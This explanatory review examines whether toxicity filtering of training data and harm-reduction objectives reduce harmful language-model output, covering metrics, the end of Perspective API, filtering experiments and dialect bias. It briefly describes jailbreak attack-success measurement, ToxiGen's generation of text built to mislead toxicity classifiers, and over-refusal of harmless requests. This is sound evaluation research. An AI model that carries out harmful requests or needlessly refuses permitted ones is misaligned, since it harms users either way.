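# Debiasing training data and harm-reduction objectives: do they prevent harmful output from language models?

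## What counts as harmful output, and how is it measured?

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, selects one, adds it and repeats the process. It learns these probabilities from a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web, that includes insults, stereotypes and instructions for crimes. Models can reproduce all of this material, and developers try to prevent that in two ways. One is to change the training text by filtering, balancing, rewriting or labelling it, which is called debiasing when the aim is more equal treatment of social groups. The other is to use a harm-reduction objective, a training goal that makes harmful replies less probable or gives them less reward. How well either method works depends a good deal on what counts as harm.

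### Three kinds of harm

Toxicity means language that will probably drive people out of a conversation because it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, uses this definition for Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for publishers and platforms (Perspective API, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). There is no single right answer to whether a text is toxic, because the definition depends on a reader's reaction. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that ratings can differ on sarcasm and political discontent, and that a rater's cultural background also matters. It is also doubtful that toxic language makes people leave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite a study in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed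 from their feeds.

Social bias means systematic differences in how a model describes, serves or judges groups of people. Researchers divide the resulting harms into representational and allocative, a distinction that *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) traces to a 2017 framework by Crawford. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, as when models associate the word "Muslim" with terrorism, an example from *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Allocative harm occurs when people lose out on jobs, loans or access to health care because a biased model helped make the decision. Benchmarks rarely capture allocative harm because it depends on real-world outcomes. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) therefore adds a stand-in that is easier to test, capability fairness, meaning that a model performs a task equally well for different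 groups. A model that handles African American English worse than standard American English can fail that test even if its output is never offensive.

Harmful output also includes compliance with harmful requests. For example, a model may courteously give a user working malware or a plan to stalk a former partner.

A method can reduce one harm without reducing another. Deleting abusive web pages removes swear words from the training text, but the remaining pages can still describe nurses as women and engineers as men, and can still explain how to break into a car. Some biases, as Welbl and colleagues point out, appear only in statistics over many samples, so a filter that judges one text at a time will tend to miss them. There is also some experimental evidence that one harm can increase while another stays about the same. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025)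 compares small models trained with and without posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. When these posts made up 10% of the data, the toxicity score on a standard set of prompts rose from 31 to 46 out of 100. The share of 200 harmful requests that the models carried out under an automated attack rose only from 80% to 82%. However, neither model had learned to refuse anything, so this share was already high without the 4chan posts and had little room to rise.

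### Where training can intervene

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so as to lower the average of

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. Nothing in this formula refers to harm. Predicting an insult correctly counts for exactly as much as predicting a line of a recipe. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives; given a question, it may well add three more questions. Most data curation happens before this stage, because the collection is then still open to change. In toxicity filtering, for instance, developers remove every document that a word list or a toxicity classifier (a program that scores text for the probability that readers would call it toxic) has flagged.

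Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example replies, or on judgements of which of two replies is better (preference training), or they let it write replies and reward the good ones. A harm-reduction objective fits naturally here because there is now a reply to penalise. But Shi and colleagues also list methods that add a fairness term to the pretraining formula, and developers also curate data in post-training, swapping gender or race terms in example texts so that the model learns to treat the groups alike.

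Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, and a customer who trains the finished assistant on school mathematics is also fine-tuning it. Two other safeguards change neither the training data nor the objective. Steering shifts a model's internal activations while it generates text, and a guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts or replies while a product is running.

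### Counting toxic continuations

To test a base model for toxicity, researchers give it the start of a sentence and score what follows. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced what became the standard set of these openings. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence, about a dozen tokens, as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts score 0.5 or more and count as toxic; the other 77,000 count as non-toxic. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each at most 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores every one.

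Two measures summarise the scores. Write $t_{p,i}$ for the score of the $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$, and $N$ for the number of prompts. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst continuation of each prompt and averages over prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\max_{1 \le i \le 25} t_{p,i}.$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the average, across prompts, of the highest toxicity score among a model's 25 continuations of each prompt. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

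Take two prompts. For prompt A, 24 continuations score 0.10 and one scores 0.90. For prompt B, 24 score 0.10 and one scores 0.30. The same fifty texts then give very different numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 | 0.60 |
| Probability of toxicity | 1 prompt of 2 | 50% |
| Average score | 6.0 / 50 | 0.12 |
| Toxic share of all continuations | 1 of 50 | 2% |

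A large gap like the one between 2% and 50% can also arise outside a tiny example. Suppose each continuation independently has a 2% chance of being toxic. The chance that all 25 are clean is $0.98^{25} \approx 0.60$, so the chance that at least one is toxic is about 40%. The score depends as much on the number of draws as on the model. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a similar multilingual test, draws ten continuations per prompt, and the same model would score 18% on it. With five draws, the number used by the benchmark suite HELM, it would score 10%. Probabilities of toxicity from different tests are therefore not comparable unless the tests use the same number of draws.

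In tests by Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2, an OpenAI base model from 2019, had a probability of toxicity of 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on non-toxic ones. Its expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 and 0.51, respectively. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, the 48% would correspond to a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation. Because the risk varies between prompts, the true average is higher, but it could still be small. Whether a small chance is acceptable depends on the product. *GLaM* (2021), which reports the same kind of test on a much larger model, says that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for applications.

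### What a score of 0.7 means

A Perspective toxicity score is the probability that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten people would perceive the comment that way. A mild insult that everybody recognises can therefore score higher than a vicious remark that half of readers miss. Welbl and colleagues likewise note that a score of 0.7 indicates more certainty than a score of 0.5, not more severity.

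Gehman and colleagues treat the score as an accurate probability because Jigsaw calibrated it, that is, adjusted scores to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw did so on a set that was half toxic and half not, which no real body of text resembles. The difference can be large. If 0.7 is right for an even mix, and the classifier then scores text of which only a tenth is toxic, Bayes' rule puts the chance that a text scored 0.7 is toxic at about 21% (assuming that toxic and harmless texts each still score as they did before). This may matter little for ranking two models on the same prompts, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how many people would take offence.

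Model output also differs from the text the classifier was trained on, which was comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. A continuation may be part of a story or news report, and the standard test cuts it off after 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues found that this is often too little context for a judgement, and that the cut can shorten a harmless word to a rude one, such as "ass", which can trigger the classifier. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs. An assistant's replies are even less like the training comments. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, and a chatbot's first paragraph can be longer than that.

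Toxicity classifiers are particularly weak at detecting hostility expressed without hostile words, and *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset built mainly to test this. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, written by GPT-3. Half are toxic and half benign, and 98.2% contain no slur, profanity or swear word. For about 14,000 of the statements, the program favoured tokens at each step that were both probable English and likely to mislead a toxicity classifier, so that toxic statements looked benign and benign ones looked toxic. The even split matters because existing classifiers had come to treat the mere mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity.

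Researchers use ToxiGen to test whether a model can tell toxic statements from benign ones, and also as a set of prompts, with Perspective scoring the model's continuations. Li and colleagues do both. A low score in the prompting version is ambiguous, because Hartvigsen and colleagues show that Perspective is among the classifiers that misclassify such statements.

### The end of Perspective API

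As of early December 2026 Perspective still works, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 29 that filtered pretraining data with it and 61 that evaluated language models with it. When the same tool does both jobs, harmful text it fails to recognize stays in the training data, and the evaluation misses similar text in the model's output.

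Perspective's toxicity scores were less stable than the literature assumed. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts after Jigsaw had retrained Perspective without telling users. The number of those same prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring the output of the 37 models in HELM changed 24 places in the ranking, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. A toxicity figure from 2020 and one from 2023 may therefore differ because the models differ or because Perspective changed, and after December nobody will be able to rescore the old texts to find out which.

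Evaluators in 2026 have not settled on a successor to Perspective, and some still use it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), for example, scores seven models with it. Hartmann and colleagues describe drawbacks to each alternative. Detoxify, the most popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's own data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's free moderation service can change while keeping the same name, a problem Perspective also had. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have public weights, but they take their definition of harm from a written policy, so results depend on who wrote it.

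Others use a general language model as the judge. *TriEval* (2026) does this specifically to avoid Perspective's changing versions. The instructions can be very short. The classifier prompt in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists six categories of abuse and requires a single digit, 0 or 1. This score is not a probability, and the two RealToxicityPrompts measures become the same number when calculated from it. If *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) is right, judges are also not interchangeable.

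### Measuring compliance and refusal

The usual measure for harmful requests is attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out, whether or not the requests are disguised. The rate depends on what counts as carrying out a request. The benchmark *HarmBench* (2024) excludes vague or very short answers and replies that merely discuss the request. It counts harmful instructions even when they come with a warning, and code with errors if the model clearly tried to do what was asked.

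Other evaluators define harmful output differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists the possible criteria: a policy violation, any reply that is not a refusal, useful help, or a task shown to have been completed. Harassing text may be harmful in itself, whereas instructions for a crime may need to be correct before they help anyone. The paper also recommends that evaluators state whether a percentage counts answers or requests. If a tester tries each of ten requests ten times and five of the requests succeed once each, the success rate is 5% of answers but 50% of requests. The same arithmetic applies to the 25 continuations.

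A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little without a measure of the same model's over-refusal. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process, because it resembles a harmful one. Test suites such as XSTest (2024) measure it.

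## Does removing toxic text from the training data make a model less toxic?

Developers score every document for toxicity, delete those above a chosen threshold and train on the rest. They expect a model that has seen few insults to rarely predict one. In controlled experiments, models trained on filtered data write less toxic text, but they still write some, and they get worse at other things. The results depend a good deal on the scoring method, because every method also flags some harmless text.

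### Three ways to score a document

The simplest method is a word list. Google researchers used one for C4, a popular collection of English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. Filtering this way takes almost no computation, and anyone can check why a page is missing. But Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* that a word list misses hateful pages that avoid the listed words and deletes pages that use those words in an academic or explanatory way.

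A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can take some account of context. It also gives a score, which lets developers decide how strict to be. However, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) argues that tools such as Perspective, which were made for sentences and comments, work poorly on whole web pages. It also argues against using only two classes, safe and toxic, because a medical article on preventing suicide can end up in the same class as a page that encourages it. The paper adds a third class, "topical", for news, research and advice about harmful subjects. It rates 2.1% to 4.1% of large web collections as toxic and another 3.4% to 10.6% as topical, so a filter that confuses the two could easily remove more topical text than toxic text.

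Ngo and colleagues proposed a third method, which uses a language model to do the scoring. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of web text. Then they wrote trigger phrases, which are short statements of the views they wanted to remove, for example a one-sentence white supremacist complaint. For each document $d$ and trigger phrase $t$, the model computed how probable the phrase would be as a continuation of the document's opening. The document's score is its highest value over all phrases,

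$$s(d) = \max_{t}\ \log p(t \mid d),$$

and the researchers deleted documents that scored above −4.0. If a racist slogan would follow naturally from a page's first paragraphs, the page probably expresses similar views. To target a new kind of rhetoric, a developer only has to write a new phrase.

This method uses only the start of each page, and it needs a fairly large model, since versions with 128 and 355 million parameters did not score reliably. Phrases about politics also worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the collection held so much news. Eleven of the researchers' colleagues labelled a sample of the results. They judged 9.4% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest. Another 6% of the marked documents discussed or rebutted hateful views, and 83% were harmless. Even so, models trained on the remaining text had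 lower toxicity scores than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered only with a word list. Perspective would have kept most of the documents that this method deleted, so the two approaches catch rather different material.

Recent audits suggest that precision is still low. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) checked a safety classifier that had flagged 4.7% of the documents in a web collection. Of 975 documents that the classifier rated severe, a second annotation rated 2.7% severe and 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code.

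Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences from Common Crawl. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by the four filters in the audit. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the figure may be lower for ordinary web text. The filters also let through 2,948 sentences that a guardrail model flagged for toxicity or for the way they represented people. This is weak evidence that the filters missed harmful text, because the students would also have kept most of what the guardrails flagged.

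### Less toxic output, more false alarms

Welbl and colleagues tested classifier filtering on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained it once on C4, which had already been filtered with its word list, and then three more times from scratch after removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The table gives the resulting probabilities of toxicity, again with 25 continuations per prompt.

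| Training data | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

On toxic prompts, the mildest filter achieved about half of the total reduction by deleting 15% of the documents. Deleting another 63% achieved the rest. The total fall, from 0.87 to 0.41, may understate the improvement for a single continuation, because the measure counts a prompt if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If all toxic prompts were equally risky, the chance that a single continuation is toxic would have dropped from about 7.8% to 2.1%, a reduction of nearly three quarters.

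Filtering at these thresholds removes far more than abusive text. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, so Perspective rated at least 96% of what the mildest filter deleted as more likely harmless than toxic. Some of it was presumably a little rude, or had a rude passage somewhere in a long page. Deleting only the plainly toxic documents might not make a model much less toxic on toxic prompts. GPT-2's training collection had about seven times C4's share of such documents, yet GPT-2's probability of toxicity on toxic prompts was 0.88, almost the same as the C4 model's. Without a prompt the difference was larger, 0.33 for GPT-2 against 0.16 for the C4 model. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

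Human ratings are especially useful here because Perspective had both filtered the training data and scored the output. Welbl and colleagues collected 300 continuations for each setting and had at least three people judge whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The average human rating fell along with the Perspective score, so the output did become less toxic.

After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective rated as likely toxic to be harmless. Bayes' rule predicts this, because false positives make up a larger share of high scores when toxic text is rare. Among the high-scoring continuations from the model with the strictest filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the automatic score further might therefore remove little besides harmless mentions of minorities.

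Filtering the model's output reduced toxicity more than filtering its training data. The model trained on ordinary C4 generated up to four versions of each continuation, and a separate classifier accepted the first one it scored as very clean, or the cleanest of the four if none passed. This lowered the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts to 0.31, less than with the strictest data filter, and required no retraining. Combining both methods lowered it further, to 0.08.

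### What the model loses

Researchers usually measure a base model's general ability by its loss on text held back from training. The loss is the average of $-\log p$ from the pretraining formula, and lower is better. With the strictest filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had roughly the same loss as a model about a third of its size (417 million parameters) trained on ordinary C4. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

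The filter is meant to make the model worse at predicting abuse, so the 34% rise in loss on the documents most likely to be toxic was intended. But loss also rose by 7% on the cleanest documents, where the increase had no benefit. It rose more for text about and by minorities than for other text. Readers would hardly have noticed the damage in short samples, where ratings for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt changed by at most 4%.

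Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested a wider range of abilities. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data, then fine-tuned each one on the same tasks, so that any systematic difference had to come from pretraining. Heavier toxicity filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it, which matters if the model is meant for content moderation. The models best at recognising toxicity were trained with an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents. Researchers disagree about whether this knowledge of toxicity also helps a model learn to avoid toxic language later.

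Filtering also hurt question answering, although the questions had nothing to do with toxicity. A threshold of 0.95, which removed 2% of C4, made no real difference. A threshold of 0.3, which removed 39%, lowered the average score across question-answering tasks by 2.7% compared with no filter.

Toxicity thresholds are hard to compare across studies. At a threshold of 0.5, Longpre and colleagues deleted 24% of their copy of C4, whereas Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6% of C4 scores that high. Longpre and colleagues' copy had not been filtered with the original word list, which would explain part of the gap. Differences in how the two studies scored long documents, or in the version of Perspective they used, may explain more.

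### Is the loss just a matter of having less data?

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models trained on filtered data may have done worse at question answering because they were trained on less text. Their other experiments make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also applied quality filters, which keep pages that resemble books, Wikipedia and a few selected websites.

| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Change in question answering |
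|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic documents deleted | 92% | +1.7% |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest-quality documents deleted | 73% | −3.1% |

Removing more than half of the training data with a quality filter slightly improved a model's performance, but removing 24% with a toxicity filter reduced it. It evidently matters which text is removed, and toxicity filters tend to remove useful text. In C4, the documents that Perspective rated as highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as the average and also scored higher for quality. In the Pile, the second collection in the study, books had the most toxic, profane and sexual content of any source but were also among the best written. Measuring how much of the effect is due to the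 amount of data removed would require deleting the same amounts at random and comparing the results.

Welbl and colleagues' set-up supports the same conclusion. They trained all their models for the same number of steps, so the models given filtered text got as much training as the others, but on a smaller pool of text. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting, where a model memorises its training text instead of learning from it.

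Offensive language in the tests does not explain why filtered models did worse. Ngo and colleagues found words from their list in 2.3% of the examples in LAMBADA, a standard benchmark, so they removed those examples and tested two small models again. The unfiltered model's score went from 49.0% to 48.9%, and the filtered model's stayed at 46.2%. They also found that adding their likelihood filter to a word list gave better results on both of their benchmarks than the word list alone, even though it left less text, but unfiltered data still gave the best results.

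### Larger models and looser filters

Those experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models that are very small by current standards. The best recent evidence on scale concerns quality filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five common filters, which each kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, performed better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more performed better with the unfiltered sample if training went on long enough.

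Larger models could benefit even from scrambled text. When the researchers added pages whose words were in random order, a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better than it had without them, unless the scrambled pages outnumbered the normal ones by eight to one. Their explanation is that scrambled text still shows which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

The researchers extrapolate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter could become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is some 300,000 times the compute used to pretrain Beam, a large open model released in November 2026, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the usual estimate of six per active parameter and token.

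The study measures loss and benchmark scores, not harm. It is still relevant to toxicity filtering, because if large models can learn something from nearly any text, then every deletion makes them somewhat less capable once compute is plentiful. Models trained without quality filters would not necessarily be more toxic, since Longpre and colleagues found that quality filters increased toxic output.

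Reflection AI saw a milder version of the same trend when developing Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It sorted English web text into twenty quality tiers and tested how many to keep. The smallest test models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. For Beam, which is much larger than the test models, it kept nine tiers, or 45% of the text.

### What developers filter now

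Reflection AI says much less about its safety filtering than about its quality filtering. The company removed "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data. It does not mention a filter for abusive or hateful text, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. It does most of its safety work in post-training.

Other developers do filter for toxicity, but more lightly than Welbl and colleagues did. For an open multilingual model, *Apertus* (2025) trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and deleted the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. A fixed percentage avoids having to decide which scores count as toxic, but it removes the same share from a clean collection as from a toxic one. For a set of Portuguese models, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) set aside 2.9 million documents with high toxicity scores, under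 1% of the collection, and published them separately for research on toxicity.

The largest companies disclose less about how they filter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found eight kinds of harm filtering, from website blacklists to toxicity classifiers. They found no description of harm filtering in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several others, and observed that descriptions had become vaguer over time.

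EU law requires AI providers to publish a summary of a model's training data by the time the model goes on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to check compliance since August 2026. The summary must describe how the provider detects and removes illegal content, according to *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, by the law firm WilmerHale. But a provider can meet this requirement without mentioning toxic language that is legal, as most of it is.

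OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives little detail about filtering. It describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and says that measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal ones. It gives no thresholds, amounts or error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's filters resemble any of those in the published experiments.

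In the 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI listed hateful and violent content among the material it filters out of its training data, but called this filtering an additional layer of defence. It said that most of the effective measures came after pretraining, because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

Some recent experiments suggest that post-training can also make a data filter redundant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed text about AI from the training data of some models and added positive examples of AI behaviour to all of them. The filtered base models scored slightly better on tests of misaligned behaviour, but the difference largely disappeared after post-training. The filter targeted discussion of AI rather than toxic language, so the result may not apply to toxicity filters.

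*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering training data can durably keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model, but filtering for toxicity does not seem to give lasting protection. The paper hypothesizes that precise facts come from a small number of documents and that a model that never reads those documents cannot easily work the facts out, whereas being rude requires no such knowledge. This fits the finding that even the model trained on the cleanest 22% of C4 produced toxic text for 41% of toxic prompts.

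If filtering is still useful as one of several safeguards, the most promising improvement may be to delete less text at a time. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. This removed medical knowledge as effectively as document filtering, with less damage to other abilities, and it worked better on larger models. A similar filter for toxicity could remove an insult from a long page and keep the rest, but Rathi and Radford tested only medical text.

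## Whose writing do toxicity filters remove?

Toxicity filters delete some harmless text, and a disproportionate share of that text mentions minorities or uses African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar. Filtering meant to reduce harm can therefore produce social bias, because it leaves less writing by and about these groups in the training data.

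Much online abuse targets minorities, so even a perfect filter would probably delete a larger share of the pages that mention them than of other pages. Existing filters are open to criticism because they also delete harmless pages more often when those pages mention minorities.

### How classifiers pick up the bias

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces the bias to the labelled comments used to train classifiers. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones because so much abuse targets minorities. If, for example, a word appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of harmless ones, a classifier that had learned these frequencies would treat the word as raising the odds of toxicity sixfold, even in a harmless text such as a wedding announcement. The labels are also unreliable, since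 annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for rudeness.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured the effect of dialect in two collections of labelled tweets. A classifier trained on one of them labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety typical of white users. These rates are based on the annotators' labels, so they leave out any harmless tweet that the annotators had wrongly labelled offensive. Perspective showed a similar bias, giving "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and an African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

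The researchers also asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. When the task gave no further information, 42.5% of the answers were yes. The figure fell to 33.1% when the task stated the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Better instructions therefore seem to remove some of the bias, although some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2022 study led by Sap found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

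Toxicity filters still often flag harmless text that contains identity terms. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) re-tested several hate-speech detectors on text written by language models. On text about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 hateful samples and 508 harmless ones, so about six in seven of its flags were wrong. The original version of the test did not show this pattern, so the figure may depend a good deal on the samples.

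### What disappears from the training data

The best-known evidence on training data comes from C4, which was filtered using a word list originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without this filter. Using an automatic dialect detector, they estimated that the filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

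Much of the deleted text was not pornographic. When the researchers sorted 100,000 deleted documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a small sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the list had correctly removed most, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage.

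The dialect figures are less certain, because the detector was trained on tweets and often fails on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers checked C4 documents that the same detector had marked as probably African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the detector gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. However, when a separate tool was used to detect grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "he at home", every feature was rarer after the word list had been applied to the collection. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but its size remains unclear.

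Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. But most of the dialect is missing because the web pages that developers collect contain very little of it. Even without the word list, the detector classified only 0.11% of C4's documents as African American English, compared with 0.07% with the list.

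Some of what the word list removed was also bad training material. The native speakers judged a larger share of the unfiltered documents to be stereotyped or inappropriate, although they hardly agreed with one another on these two questions. They thought 51% of the filtered texts that showed features of the dialect probably did not come from a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating Black speech in advertising.

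### What the model loses

Xu and colleagues tested how detoxifying a language model affects its ability to predict different kinds of text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic comments or used classifiers and smaller models to guide its output. These methods don't filter pretraining data, but they depend on the same kind of biased labels. The researchers measured perplexity ($e^{\text{loss}}$), which is higher when a model predicts text badly. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and another method, at its strongest setting, raised this ratio to almost 400.

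Welbl and colleagues found the same tendency after filtering pretraining data. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors about equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but the filtered model did worse on those about actresses. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict, but its loss increased the most after filtering. Filtering therefore created new gaps, and it also widened existing ones, including one between dialects. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, and filtering increased the loss more for the tweets in African American English.

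The researchers also used tweets in both dialects as prompts. The automatic figures below are probabilities of toxicity over 25 continuations. The human figures are average ratings of single continuations, where 0 means harmless and 1 means toxic.

| Training data | Automatic, African American English | Automatic, white-aligned | Human, African American English | Human, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
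| Ordinary C4 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The filtered model still scores clearly higher on the automatic toxicity measure when the prompt is in African American English. Human raters found similar levels for both dialects, which Welbl and colleagues take as a warning against relying on automatic scores. But the raters saw only 100 continuations per setting, and the standard errors for the filtered model are 0.03 and 0.04. If all prompts were equally risky, probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14 would correspond to toxic shares of about 1.0% and 0.6% of single continuations, a difference too small to detect in a sample of 100. The human ratings are consistent with a biased classifier, but they do not prove that the dialect gap in the output is not real.

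Loss has a weakness of its own, which Welbl and colleagues demonstrate for filters on a model's output. Suppose a filter accepts every text $x$ with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. If the model alone would write $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the filtered system writes it with probability $q(x) \ge \varepsilon\,p(x)$. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most

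$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

A filter that rejected 99 of every 100 texts about women would raise the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.046, even though the system would almost stop writing about women. For data filters too, the researchers advise treating a large gap in loss as evidence of bias without taking a small gap as evidence of fairness.

### Different filters remove different people

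Few developers check for any of this. The report on Dolma, an open collection whose developers tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects, is a notable exception among the technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed.

The two researchers therefore ran seven filters themselves, on five samples of about 103,000 Common Crawl documents each. They looked for mentions of people listed in Wikipedia and Wikidata, and sorted those people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" covers people with origins in former colonies, including minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

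| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
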